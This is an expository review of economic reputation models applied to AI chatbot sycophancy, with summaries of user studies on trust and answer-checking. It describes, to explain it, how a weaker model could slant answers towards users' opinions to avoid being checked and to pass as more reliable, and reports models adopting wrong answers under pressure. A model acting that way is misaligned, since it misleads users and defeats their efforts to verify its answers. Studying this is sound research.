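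Two chatbots that grade essays illustrate the difference. The first adds ten points to every grade. A student who knows this can subtract the ten points, and she can compare her drafts even if she doesn't know it. The second gives every essay an 85. If the average essay deserves an 85, this chatbot's average slant is zero, but its grades can't help her tell a good draft from a bad one. Average slant is thus a poor measure of harm, and researchers who test for sycophancy should also measure how much the answers vary with the evidence.

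Ottaviani and Sørensen describe such a test for forecasters. If forecasts are unbiased but crude, they should be right on average, and public information should not improve them. The forecaster's private evidence should still improve them, because the forecasts left some of it out. But researchers can rarely see a human expert's private evidence. They might get closer with a language model by asking it the same question without revealing the evaluator's opinion, then using that answer as a stand-in for the model's private evidence.

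### Advisers who know how good they are

The expert who leaned towards the prior didn't know his own ability. If he does know it, he may exaggerate instead.

Suppose a user expects a loss of 2 kilos, and two advisers both have evidence that points to 10. One adviser's evidence is as precise as the user's prior, so his best estimate is 6. The other's is four times as precise, so his best estimate is 8.4. Better advisers tend to end up farther from the prior, so a user who expects advisers to report their best estimates will take a large departure from her own opinion as a sign of ability. In the version with normal distributions, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that every adviser she believes to be honest wants to exaggerate, even though she will later see the truth.

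The direction of the adviser's bias also depends on whether the evaluator takes the number to be the raw evidence or the best estimate. If she expects the raw evidence, the adviser still leans towards her prior in the paper's examples, though in one of them abler advisers lean less. A user who asks a chatbot for a figure seldom specifies which she wants.

Exaggeration can survive in equilibrium when there are two possible answers, A and B. Suppose A has a prior probability of 0.95 and an expert who knows he is 90% accurate sees evidence for B. He should believe that B is right with probability 0.32, but in the most informative equilibrium he still names B. Less able experts with the same evidence sometimes defer to the prior and name A, so naming B makes him look able.

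Ottaviani and Sørensen warn against drawing a general rule from such cases. A rational evaluator corrects for any bias that always runs in one direction, so some experts who give a particular report must be overstating what they believe and others understating it. In their examples, the abler experts more often lean towards the expected answer in equilibrium, because they give the same reports as less able colleagues with milder opinions. Ottaviani and Sørensen also cite earlier models in which exaggeration does persist, including one where the expert makes the decision himself instead of advising and another where the evaluator judges forecasts by a simple statistical rule. Both conditions could matter for AI systems, which increasingly act on their own conclusions and which people often compare by simple scores.

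A company that tests its models thoroughly resembles the expert who knows his ability, so these results, like Cheng and Reshidi's, suggest that concern for reputation alone would produce exaggeration. But the chatbots described at the start mostly erred towards agreement. If reputation is the cause, their evaluators probably resemble Prendergast's boss or Gentzkow and Shapiro's reader, who can't check the answer, more than someone who compares each forecast with the outcome. The balance between exaggeration and agreement could change again if evaluators check surprising answers more often than expected ones.

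Ottaviani and Sørensen find that competition doesn't make advisers more distinctive if the experts' errors are independent and each one's payoff depends in the ordinary way on everybody's ability. An expert's report then affects only his own reputation, so he behaves as he would alone. Their result doesn't cover a market in which the adviser with the best reputation gets all the business. The independence assumption is also doubtful for chatbots, since companies train them on much of the same text.

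### Advisers who may not be honest

So far the evaluator has doubted only the adviser's competence. If she also doubts his motives, he has a reason to look honest.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows how someone with doubtful motives can become credible by giving accurate and valuable information over time, and when he gains by exploiting that credibility. Suppose an adviser earns 1 in every period in which a client trusts him, and his discount factor is 0.9. Lasting trust is then worth 10. A lie that brings in 8 and ends the relationship isn't worth telling, but one that brings in 15 is, as long as such opportunities are rare. Even if he has told the truth a thousand times before such an opportunity arises, his record shows that lying wasn't worthwhile on those occasions, and is weak evidence of how he will act when the stakes are higher.

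In a later version by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, which Morris describes, the adviser's evidence is unreliable. A false report may then be an honest mistake, so an adviser who lies doesn't lose all his credibility when his report turns out to be false. Both papers assume that the good adviser simply tells the truth.

Morris drops that assumption. His good adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants and cares about reputation only because he wants people to listen to him later, but he may still lie. One of Morris's examples is a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. If he had argued for better relations, people would have suspected him of being soft on communism and discounted his advice on everything else.

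The same argument works with flattery as the suspected bias. Suppose a writer asks whether her draft is ready, and half of all drafts are. An adviser can tell with 75% accuracy. She thinks that he is equally likely to be honest or a flatterer, and flatterers always say that the draft is ready. Morris's formulas then give her belief that he is honest, starting from 50%:

| What the adviser says | What she later finds | Belief that he is honest |
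| --- | --- | --- |
| Not ready | Either | 100% |
| Ready | It was ready | 43% |
| Ready | It was not ready | 20% |

Praise damages an honest adviser's reputation for honesty even when it turns out to be correct, because flatterers praise more often than honest advisers do. His later advice then has less influence. The next time he says that a draft is ready, a writer who fully trusts him will raise her estimate of the chance that it is ready from 50% to 75%, but one who thinks there is a 20% chance he is honest will raise hers only to 53%. He therefore has a reason to criticise a draft that he thinks is good.

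With these numbers, the temptation is weak. If the harm from a bad decision is measured by the squared error in the writer's estimate, the next decision has to matter about twelve times as much as this one before an honest adviser will consider lying. But the temptation reinforces itself as the future becomes more important. If honest advisers criticise more often, the writer learns less about the draft from criticism, so a false criticism does less damage and is easier to justify. Praise also makes the writer more suspicious of the adviser. Morris proves that if the future matters enough, the adviser's words contain no information. Even a flatterer then has no reason to insist on praise, since nobody would believe it.

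A longer relationship doesn't necessarily make this worse. An honest adviser who keeps telling the truth will eventually earn a good reputation anyway, so a patient one gains less by lying to earn it sooner. But Morris also shows by example that communication can fail even with an extremely patient adviser.

The evaluator's suspicion also has benefits. Flatterers may criticise more often to seem honest, which makes their advice more useful, and the evaluator learns which advisers to trust. Morris calls these the discipline effect and the sorting effect. The loss of honest praise corresponds to his political correctness effect, and any of the three can dominate.

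The result depends on a suspected bias whose direction everyone knows. If the bad adviser wants the opposite of what the evaluator wants, the good adviser loses nothing by telling the truth. The same holds if the evaluator suspects two opposite biases equally and there are only two possible messages, although with more messages advisers would cluster in the middle. Lying also becomes less attractive if the good adviser values truthfulness for its own sake, and honest advice is still possible if he can prove afterwards what he knew.

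The direction of a chatbot's slant could therefore change as users learn about sycophancy. Users who take praise as a sign of quality reward flattery rather than accuracy. If they come to see praise as a sign of sycophancy, they reward criticism instead, whether or not the work deserves it.

### When reputation ends the relationship

In Morris's model, the decision maker always consults the adviser. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, let her decline to, and find that the adviser's concern for reputation can then destroy all the value of the relationship.

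Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, explains their example, in which a series of motorists each decide whether to hire the same mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists can see which repairs the mechanic did but not which ones the cars needed.

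Suppose the right repair is worth 10 to the motorist and the wrong one costs her 15. A bad mechanic does the right repair half the time, so hiring him costs her 2.5 on average. If good mechanics always did the right repair, she would hire a mechanic with up to an 80% chance of being bad.

Suppose a mechanic has a 10% chance of being bad. Each engine he replaces doubles the odds that he is, because a good mechanic would do so only half the time. After five engines in a row the chance is 78%, and after a sixth it would be 88%, so nobody would hire him again. If the sixth car really needs an engine, a good mechanic who cares enough about future business will do a tune-up instead, to prove he isn't bad. The sixth motorist can work this out, and she stays away because she doesn't want a mechanic who will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. But then the fifth engine ends his career, and the same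 reasoning applies to the fifth motorist, then the fourth, and so on back to the first.

No motorist ever hires the mechanic, however small the initial chance that he is bad, if his discount factor exceeds (u + w)/(2u + w), where u is the gain from a right repair and w is the loss from a wrong one. In the example, this threshold is 25/35, or about 0.71. This result assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic once they know he is good. Without that assumption, they may sometimes hire the mechanic, but his payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

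*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies two main conditions for this kind of collapse. Taking part must be optional for the short-term players, and every action that would make them want to take part must risk making the long-term player look bad. Wolitzky explains that it helps if some mechanics are known to do the right repair regardless of reputation, but only if there are enough of them. When both these mechanics and the bad ones are rare, the good ones must vastly outnumber the bad.

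Forgetting does little to solve this problem. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that the market still fails if motorists remember many recent periods, because one refusal to hire leads to others. The market survives if they remember only a few, but only because they never learn enough about the mechanic to change their decisions.

Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses are avoidable if all parties have long-run objectives. A regular user of a chatbot may therefore be safer than a series of strangers who read its public record. However, this result depends on what the evaluator fears. *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) considers doubts about expertise and finds that an uninformed recommender's career concerns never help the consumer and, if strong enough, can end the market even when the consumer is there for the long run.

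The mechanic's story only partly fits chatbots. Like the motorists, users can easily leave, and they often don't learn whether the answer they got was right. But most users have stayed despite years of complaints about flattery. They may find chatbots useful enough for answers they can check, or they may suspect flattery less strongly than the motorists suspect unnecessary engine replacements.

### Keeping promises and keeping a good score

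A reputation for keeping one's word is more flexible than a reputation for always doing the same thing. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) gives the example of a firm whose cost of producing high quality varies. If customers trust the firm, delivering high quality earns it 1 when the cost is low and loses it 1 when the cost is high. If the cost is low 70% of the time, a firm that maintains trust by always delivering high quality averages 0.4. A firm with a reputation for honesty could announce low quality when the cost is high, earn nothing from that customer and average 0.7.

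Honesty doesn't guarantee this payoff. If customers believe that only an opportunist would promise high quality, an honest firm will avoid making the promise. Customers will then have no reason to change their minds, and the firm may earn nothing. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a little uncertainty about what the firm can do solves the problem. If there is a 1% chance that it can deliver only high quality and a 1% chance that it can deliver only low quality, even an honest firm must sometimes make each announcement. Neither announcement can then be too damaging, and a sufficiently patient firm earns at least about 0.67.

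This is the most encouraging result for honesty, but it concerns promises about one's own actions, and customers need a record of whether the firm kept them. An AI agent that says it will run a set of tests before submitting its code is in a similar position, but a chatbot that gives its opinion of a poem is not.

Public records are often incomplete. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study a seller of used phones whose honesty score goes up when he admits that a phone is poor and down when a buyer catches him lying about one. Lies that nobody detects leave the score unchanged. If he lies about a share u of the poor phones and buyers detect a share γ (gamma) of those lies, the score settles at

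(1 − u)/(1 − u + γu)

A seller who lies half the time and gets caught in 20% of his lies has a score of 83%, although his true honesty rate is 50%. A chatbot that calls weak essays strong could have a similarly inflated score if few users ever find out.

The seller's whole gain from managing his score comes from this premium. Buyers who know the detection rate can work back from 83% to 50%. He does best against these buyers by always telling the truth or always lying, depending on how they respond. This differs from Holmström's model, where a naive evaluator gets exactly as much slant as one who corrects for it.

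Sobel's pattern of building up trust and then exploiting it mostly doesn't benefit the seller here. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that when the score adjusts slowly, no strategy earns more than keeping it at a single well-chosen level. In their simulations, cycling between building trust and exploiting it earns more if demand is seasonal, and letting the score move within a wide band earns more if switching between honesty and lying is costly. At the best level, the seller is more truthful if buyers would lose a lot from a bad phone, and less truthful if they would greatly regret missing a good one.

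### Which assumption gives which direction

| What the evaluator knows or suspects | Direction of the answer | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She can compare a report only with her own opinion | Towards her opinion | Prendergast |
| She can't check, and good sources usually confirm the prior | Towards the prior | Gentzkow and Shapiro |
| She learns the truth; the adviser doesn't know his ability | Towards the prior if she expects honesty; imprecise but unbiased in equilibrium | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
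| She learns the truth and expects best estimates; the adviser knows his ability | Exaggerated, if she believes he is honest | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
| She suspects hostile motives | Honest until a lie pays enough | Sobel |
| She suspects a bias in a known direction | Away from that bias, even against the evidence | Morris |
| She suspects such a bias and can walk away | Away from that bias, until nobody asks | Ely and Välimäki |
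| She sees whether promises were kept and isn't sure what was possible | Honesty pays | Fudenberg and colleagues |
| She trusts a score that misses undetected lies | Often a steady mixture of truth and lies | Arcaklioglu and Eksin |

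## What happens when evaluators check surprising answers more often?

In most of the models so far, what the adviser says doesn't affect whether the evaluator later learns the truth. When it does, the adviser can also protect a reputation by saying things that nobody will check. This idea goes back to the second half of Holmström's paper, which is about investments rather than effort.

### Avoiding the test

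Holmström's cautious manager avoids investments because their outcomes reveal information about his talent, and some reveal more than others. Suppose the firm thinks he has a 50% chance of being talented, and he can choose between two projects. One succeeds 90% of the time under a talented manager and 10% under an untalented one, while the other succeeds 55% and 45% of the time. Both succeed half the time overall, so if they also pay the same, the firm has no reason to prefer either. But the firm's estimate of the chance that he is talented moves to 90% or 10% after the first project, and only to 55% or 45% after the second. A manager who dislikes risk prefers the second project because failure would lower that estimate only slightly.

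In Holmström's other example, the manager doesn't mind risk, and the result is worse. Each project gains or loses 1. A talented manager's project succeeds with probability s, which only he can see and which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An untalented manager's project succeeds half the time. The firm wants the manager to invest whenever s is above 0.5.

Suppose the firm expects him to do that and again puts his chance of being talented at 50%. The projects he proposes then have an average s of 0.75, so a success raises the firm's belief to 60% and a failure lowers it to 33%. For a project with an s of 0.75, his expected gain and loss in standing cancel out. With an s of 0.6 he expects to lose standing, so he keeps quiet about a project that is worth doing. If the firm realises this and expects only projects above 0.75, their average s is 0.875, and he now expects to lose standing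 by proposing anything below that. Each rise in the cutoff raises the average, which raises the cutoff again, until he proposes nothing at all. Holmström compares this to George Akerlof's market for "lemons", where sellers of good used cars withdraw because buyers can't tell them from sellers of bad ones.

He also mentions reasons why the problem may be milder in practice. For instance, a manager who knows that the firm underrates him will take risks to prove himself.

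Advisers can avoid having their judgement tested by persuading people not to act. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, give the example of a film critic reviewing a little-known director. Suppose such films are good 40% of the time, and the critic is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a mediocre one, who is right 60% of the time. If the critic likes the film, the chance that it is good rises to 67%. If the critic then recommends it, people will see it and find out whether it is good, and on average they will put the chance that the critic is a good judge at 47%. (This is below 50% because liking an unpromising film is a sign of poor judgement.) If the critic pans it, readers who expect honest reviews will stay away, never learn whether it is good, and raise their estimate to 53%. A critic who wants to be thought a good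 judge will therefore pan the film, even though it is probably good.

Camara and Dupuis also find that a higher reputation can make an expert less credible, because a famous critic's bad review keeps more people away and so leaves less evidence of whether the review was right. They call this the guru effect.

### A model that is worse than advertised

Cheng and Reshidi's theory of sycophancy centres on a similar motive. A company advertises how well its model does on, say, graduate-level mathematics. A user who asks about something else doesn't know whether the model is equally reliable there. It may meet what Cheng and Reshidi call the advertised standard, in which case it honestly reports its best estimate. Or it may be weaker, in which case its answers follow a rule the company chose in advance. The user knows the rule but not which model she is facing. After seeing the answer, she may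 check it, which reveals the truth, and she then revises her belief.

The company wants her to believe she has the advertised standard. It gets no reward for agreeing with her and faces no direct penalty when she checks.

Cheng and Reshidi measure a model's reliability by the weight its best estimate gives to its own evidence rather than to the prior. In their main example, this weight is 0.3 for the weaker model and 0.97 for the advertised standard. They call the weaker model's weight its "domain precision", though both weights are shares of the total precision rather than precisions in the usual sense. For the user who expects to lose 2 kilos on a diet, with a standard deviation of 4, the advertised standard's best estimate is typically off by 0.7 kilos and the weaker model's by 3.3.

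The weaker model's honest answers also stay closer to her opinion. If both models answered honestly and she started with a 50% belief that she has the advertised standard, an answer of 2 kilos would lower that belief to 36%, and an answer of 6 would raise it to 64%. Reputation alone therefore favours exaggeration here, whereas it favours conformity in Gentzkow and Shapiro's setting, which has two possible answers.

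The company's goal is to keep the logarithm of her odds as high as possible on average. Cheng and Reshidi prove that this amounts to minimising a loss with three parts:

loss = D + D₀ × E[c] + E[c × a²]/(2v)

Here c is the chance that she checks a given answer, a is the slant, v is the variance of the advertised standard's errors, and E is the average over all the answers the weaker model might give.

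D measures how differently the two models' answers are spread. It matters even if the evaluator never checks, because she knows how often each model would give the answer in front of her. In this example, D is 0.24 when answers are honest. D₀ is the average damage from checking an honest answer, which comes from the weaker model's larger errors. It equals ½(R − 1 − ln R), where R, the ratio of the two error variances, is 0.7/0.03, or about 23.3. D₀ is therefore about 9.6, which makes a check about 40 times as revealing as the answer alone. The last part is the extra damage from slant, which arises because a slanted answer tends to be farther from the truth.

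### Why honesty is never the best policy

Suppose the weaker model answers honestly and the company considers a small slant. Halving the slant halves the company's gain but cuts the damage to a quarter, since the damage depends on a². A small enough slant in a helpful direction is therefore always worthwhile. Honesty could be optimal only if no direction helped, which would require the incentive to give bold answers and the incentive to avoid a check to cancel out exactly at every possible answer. They can't, because the evidence in favour of the advertised standard grows without limit as answers get bolder, while the average loss from a check of an honest answer is 9.6 however bold the answer is.

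The checking rule decides the direction and size of the slant. If the user checks a fixed share c of answers at random, the company's best rule is to multiply every departure from her opinion by the same factor k. With q for the domain precision and Q for the advertised one, k solves

1/k − (q/Q)k = c × q/(1 − Q) × (k − 1)

In the example, this becomes 1/k − 0.309k = 10c(k − 1). The last column shows what the user hears if the weaker model's best estimate is 4 kilos.

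| Share of answers checked at random | Stretch | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.80 | 5.6 kilos |
| A quarter | 1.19 | 4.4 kilos |
| All | 1.06 | 4.1 kilos |

Without checks, a stretch of 1.80 makes the weaker model's answers spread exactly like the advertised standard's. Checks discourage this, but some exaggeration survives even if the evaluator checks everything. Cheng and Reshidi correctly conclude that no way of checking makes the model honest, but the remaining error of 0.1 kilos hardly matters when the model typically misses by 3.3 kilos.

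### When surprise attracts checks

Suppose the user rarely checks answers that match her opinion and checks others more often the further they are from it. Cheng and Reshidi use the rule c = 0.25 × (1 − e^(−10d²)), where c is the probability that she checks an answer and d is the answer's distance from her opinion in standard deviations of her prior. In the diet example, she checks 4% of answers that are half a kilo from her opinion, 12% of those 1 kilo away and 23% of those 2 kilos away, and the rate levels off at 25%.

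If the best estimate is 4 kilos, an honest answer has a 23% chance of being checked, so the expected damage from checking is 0.23 × 9.6, or 2.2. Answering 3 instead lowers the chance of a check to 12%. A check would then reveal the slant as well, but the expected damage still falls to 1.2. If a quarter of all answers were checked at random, answering 3 instead of 4 would raise the expected damage from 2.4 to 2.7.

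The company doesn't make the model always agree with the user, because such a model would be easy to tell from the advertised standard. It balances the two concerns by aiming for the advertised standard's distribution of answers, but with less weight on those checked more often. Each answer's weight is scaled in proportion to e^(−D₀c), which is 71% at half a kilo, 33% at 1 kilo and 11% at 2 kilos. If this adjusted distribution has more answers close to her opinion than the weaker model would honestly give, every optimal rule is sycophantic for some answers.

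Cheng and Reshidi solved the example numerically. The weaker model shifts its answer towards the user's opinion whenever its best estimate is within about 1.4 standard deviations of that opinion, or 3 kilos here. This happens in about 85% of cases, counting any shift, however small. When its estimate is farther away, the model exaggerates the difference, because a bolder answer is then hardly more likely to be checked. The pattern depends on the checking rule. If the checking rate started to rise only at a greater distance, the model would exaggerate near her opinion, flatter her at middling distances and exaggerate again beyond them.

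Differences in how often the user checks surprising and unsurprising answers affect sycophancy more than the overall rate of checking. With the same two precisions, the theory predicts some sycophancy even if the user checks 90% of unsurprising answers, as long as the rate rises steeply enough from 90% to 100% as answers become more surprising.

Their last main theorem covers companies whose advertised precision approaches 1. The first part of the loss then stops mattering, and the company minimises the chance of a check multiplied by the expected squared error that a check would reveal. Suppose the user checks 10% of answers that match her opinion, plus 1 percentage point for every kilo of difference. A weaker model with a best estimate of 4 then says 3.5. In the limit, the company moves its answer towards her opinion at every distance where checking rises with surprise. So over any fixed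 range of such distances, a company that advertises high enough precision will flatter throughout.

### Differences between topics

Unlike most explanations of sycophancy, this one predicts that it varies by topic, because a model's precision varies by domain. At a fixed advertised precision, sycophancy disappears both as the model becomes as good as advertised and as it becomes useless. A model that is nearly as good as advertised loses little by being checked. A useless model's best estimates are so close to the user's opinion that it must spread its answers further from that opinion to look competent. Widening the gap between advertised and actual reliability therefore makes sycophancy more common if the model is advertised as better, but eventually makes it rarer if the model itself gets worse.

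If two topics get the same scrutiny and the advertised precision is high enough, the theory predicts a larger slant on the topic where the model's remaining uncertainty is greater relative to the usual spread of its answers. That ratio is 2.3 at a domain precision of 0.3 and 0.25 at 0.8. This implies more flattery on weak topics, while the result for useless models implies less. Both can hold because what counts as "high enough" depends on the topics. But a researcher who hasn't estimated both precisions could read either pattern as support for the theory.

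Cheng and Reshidi cite two studies of differences between topics. One, *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025), gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once on their own and once with a user who claimed expertise and endorsed a wrong option. GPT-4 adopted the wrong option on 94% of international law questions and 43% of elementary mathematics questions. For GPT-5 the rates were 5% and 0%. Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a very small model, gave in about 97% of the time on both. The difference is not simply between law and mathematics, because GPT-4 gave in on 89% of college mathematics questions but 66% of anatomy questions.

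Celebi and colleagues suggest that models conform more where they are less certain. That fits the theory, but also simpler explanations. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that is unsure of its answer should give that opinion some weight. Multiple-choice questions are also less like Cheng and Reshidi's setting than Gentzkow and Shapiro's, where conformity arises even when evaluators check surprising and expected answers equally often.

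The other study, *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2023), found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families tended to go along with users' views on politics and philosophy, while the larger ones mostly resisted wrong hints on questions with an objective answer. In arithmetic, though, models still often agreed with wrong numbers that were close to the right one. The contrast between opinion and objective questions is hard for the theory to explain, because nobody can look up the true answer to a philosophical question, and without checks the theory predicts exaggeration rather than agreement. A more natural explanation is that raters like agreement.

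Neither study measured how often users check answers, so neither tests the mechanism. A direct test would hold the topic and the model's accuracy fixed and vary only which answers people check.

### What the theory assumes

The company must know how reliable its model is on the user's topic. Companies test their models by subject, but a user's question may fall in a narrow area that no test covers. A company that doesn't know is more like Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert who is unsure of his own ability, and he leans towards the prior for a different reason.

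The company must also commit to its rule. Cheng and Reshidi argue that this suits AI, since a company shapes the model's general habits in training and can't weigh each question as it arrives. It is less plausible that users know the rule. If a user wrongly assumes that a weak model would answer honestly, she treats boldness as better evidence than it is, and the company exaggerates more. With a quarter of answers checked at random, the best stretch in the example would be 1.41 instead of 1.19. In Holmström's model, by contrast, this naivety makes no difference to the slant.

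Other predictions from Holmström's repeated setting don't carry over either. His evaluator sees many results and slowly becomes certain, so the slant fades. Cheng and Reshidi's user sees only one answer, and her knowledge of the rule replaces a long record. Her initial belief about the company drops out of the loss, so a company she trusts at 90% slants as much as one she trusts at 10%. Their model has no discount factor and doesn't predict whether flattery grows or fades over a relationship.

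Measuring trust in log odds also matters, because a fall from 1% to 0.01% then counts about as much as a fall from 50% to 1%. Cheng and Reshidi justify this scale with a user who gathers evidence over many questions and leaves once she is sure enough that the model is weak. But if she has already left at 1%, a further fall doesn't hurt the company, so the theory overstates how much the company fears a check that goes very badly.

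The flattery results from the paper's most doubtful assumption, that users check surprising answers more often. Cheng and Reshidi take this habit as given, and in an appendix they ask whether a rational user would have it. If she only wants an accurate estimate and expects honest answers, she should instead check the answers that match her opinion more often, because she learns the most from checking those. If she starts out thinking the stronger and weaker models are equally likely, an answer that matches her opinion leaves her with a typical error of 2.7 kilos, because it probably came from the weaker model. The typical error is 2.1 kilos after an answer 4 kilos from her opinion, and only 0.8 after one 8 kilos away.

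Checking surprising answers makes sense if the stakes rise fast enough as answers become more surprising. For example, an employee whose boss blames her only for mistakes that follow a change of plan has little reason to check advice to carry on as before. But this argument assumes the answers are honest. If she understood that her checking habits lead the weaker model to give more agreeable answers, she would have a further reason to check those.

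### Do people check surprising answers more?

Some people say they check AI answers more often when the answers surprise them. In interviews for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one user reported checking answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me". Another said they were more likely to check when an error would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical.

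Surveys give weaker support. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly, and 94.7% said they check answers some of the time but not always. Asked whether they check only when something seems obviously false, they averaged 3.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to neutral. High stakes prompt checking for 38.9% of them, they said. The theory predicts flattery when people check surprising answers more often, but a medical question has high stakes whether or not the answer is surprising. If people check every medical answer at the same high rate, the theory predicts slight exaggeration in medicine rather than flattery.

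People's reports of checking also differ from their behaviour. In the survey for *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% said that they compare AI answers with outside sources. The figure was 91.5% among people who had trouble with unreliable answers and 80.8% among the rest, so bad experiences may make people more careful in general. But *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded behaviour on several chatbots, and on each one participants hovered over or clicked on the sources less than 25% of the time. They often accepted a plausible answer without looking at its references. This is consistent with people checking unsurprising answers less, although the low rates could equally reflect a general reluctance to check anything.

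Some evidence suggests that how much people check depends on the answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing users how uncertain a model was. With one of them, people did less outside checking when the model was right than when it was wrong. But they may have been reacting to the displayed uncertainty rather than to surprise at the answer.

The most detailed evidence suggests that checking depends mainly on the person rather than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and recorded which web pages they opened. Whether people checked depended mainly on their habits and their trust in chatbots. Some checked regardless of the context, while others trusted the chatbot by default.

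But the questions were obscure, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror. Few participants probably had a firm opinion for the chatbot to contradict, so surprise had little chance to affect whether they checked. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research by Elsweiler and colleagues in which people failed to check results that confirmed what they already believed. A better test would ask people for their own estimate first, vary how far the chatbot's answer is from it, and record whether they check.

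If checking is a personal habit, Cheng and Reshidi's mechanism produces no flattery. If half of a company's users check every answer and the other half check none, a company that must choose one rule for everybody is in the same position as if half the answers were checked at random. Its best policy in the example is to exaggerate by a factor of 1.11.

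## How do people revise their trust after sycophantic answers?

Flattery improves a chatbot's reputation only if evaluators think better of the chatbot after an agreeable answer. In Holmström's model, evaluators also know how much flattery to expect and subtract it. Recent experiments support the first assumption when they compare an agreeable chatbot with one that contradicts people or stays neutral. The second assumption is harder to test, and the main result supporting it has a simpler explanation.

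### Being told you are right

The best-known evidence that agreement raises trust comes from two experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal quarrels. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four situations from Reddit. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and GPT-4o had disagreed. Each participant read one reply that sided with either the poster or the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the model to treat each participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

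Participants then rated the AI on performance trust (whether it is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous) and moral trust (qualities such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill). In the live conversations, the agreeable version scored 8% higher on performance trust and 9% higher on moral trust. In the imagined quarrels, it scored 6% higher on both. In both experiments, people rated themselves 13% more likely to use the agreeable AI again for similar questions (about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations). They also called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving version, so many of them evidently didn't see its agreement as a bias.

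The size of these effects depends on the comparison, though. In the live experiment, the disapproving version was told to call people's actions unjustified whatever they had done, while the agreeable one endorsed actions about as often as commercial chatbots do. The 13% is therefore roughly the difference between an ordinary chatbot and one that condemns its users. The live experiment did not test an honest adviser, which would side with some people and against others.

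Agreement also helped less when the reply was warm. In the imagined quarrels, half of the replies had a machine-like style and half sounded like a close friend. The researchers' estimates imply that taking the person's side raised willingness to return by about 0.8 points in the machine-like style but by less than 0.3 in the friendly one. They also imply that taking the person's side did not raise moral trust in the friendly style.

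Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern when 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots adopted the person's view, and two presented both sides. In each pair, one praised the person and the other kept a neutral tone. The chatbot that agreed seemed more authentic than the balanced one when both kept a neutral tone (4.09 against 3.71 out of 7), but less authentic when both praised the person (3.55 against 4.03). Sun and Wang suggest that people accept either agreement or praise at face value but start to suspect a motive when they get both.

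Their evidence about trust is weaker. They infer that agreement affected trust through perceived authenticity, and praise also raised trust by making the chatbot seem more like a person. The difference in tone was also small, with participants rating the praising chatbots 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81. But if both experiments are right, a system designed only to protect its reputation would agree with people without effusive praise, and users would find this sycophancy harder to notice.

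### Agreeing with wrong answers

On factual questions, agreement can lower trust. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three such questions, including the month in which Napoleon died. Participants guessed each answer before giving a final one. In between, they had to consult a chatbot on the first question and could choose whether to consult it on the other two. Half used the standard ChatGPT of the time, and half used a version Carro had customised to agree with them. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 (94%) consulted it and followed its answer all three times, compared with 29 (58%) of the 50 with the agreeable version.

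This result may differ from the one for quarrels because a factual error, such as a wrong date, is easy to expose, whereas nobody can prove who was right in a family argument. To test the effect of exposing errors, Carro told half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among people with the agreeable chatbot, self-reported trust fell significantly in those who saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but not in those who didn't (p = 0.26).

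Their behaviour differed less. Of the 25 people who saw the correct answers, 13 followed the agreeable chatbot throughout, compared with 16 of the 25 who didn't see them. Fifteen of those 16 said its answers were not reliable or accurate, although nobody had shown them an error, and twelve said explicitly that this was because it tended to agree with them. Visible errors therefore explain at most part of the distrust.

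They could follow a chatbot they distrusted just by keeping their own guess, because it repeated that guess. The 58% therefore probably overstates how much people trusted it. Other features of the experiment make sycophancy look worse than it usually would. The customised chatbot agreed so blatantly that Carro couldn't tell whether people objected to its tone or its substance. Carro also excluded 70 participants, some because the agreeable chatbot had malfunctioned and put accuracy first.

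How people revise their trust may depend as much on what they want from the answer as on whether they can check it. Someone who asks when Napoleon died needs information, and gets none if the AI just repeats their guess. Someone who describes a quarrel already has an opinion and may mostly want to hear that it is reasonable. The two kinds of question differ in both respects, so comparing the two experiments can't show which one matters more.

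### More agreement than usual

The agreeable chatbots in these conversations had instructions to always take the user's side. For a company, it matters more whether making its chatbot slightly more agreeable would improve the chatbot's reputation.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, one agreed gently, and one agreed even at the expense of the facts. On a test in which a user repeatedly pushes for a different answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the one with no special instructions 60%, and the most agreeable one 9%. The researchers then had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, and 198 others use one for feedback on their emails.

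People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they didn't rate either agreeable version significantly higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could have missed a small difference.

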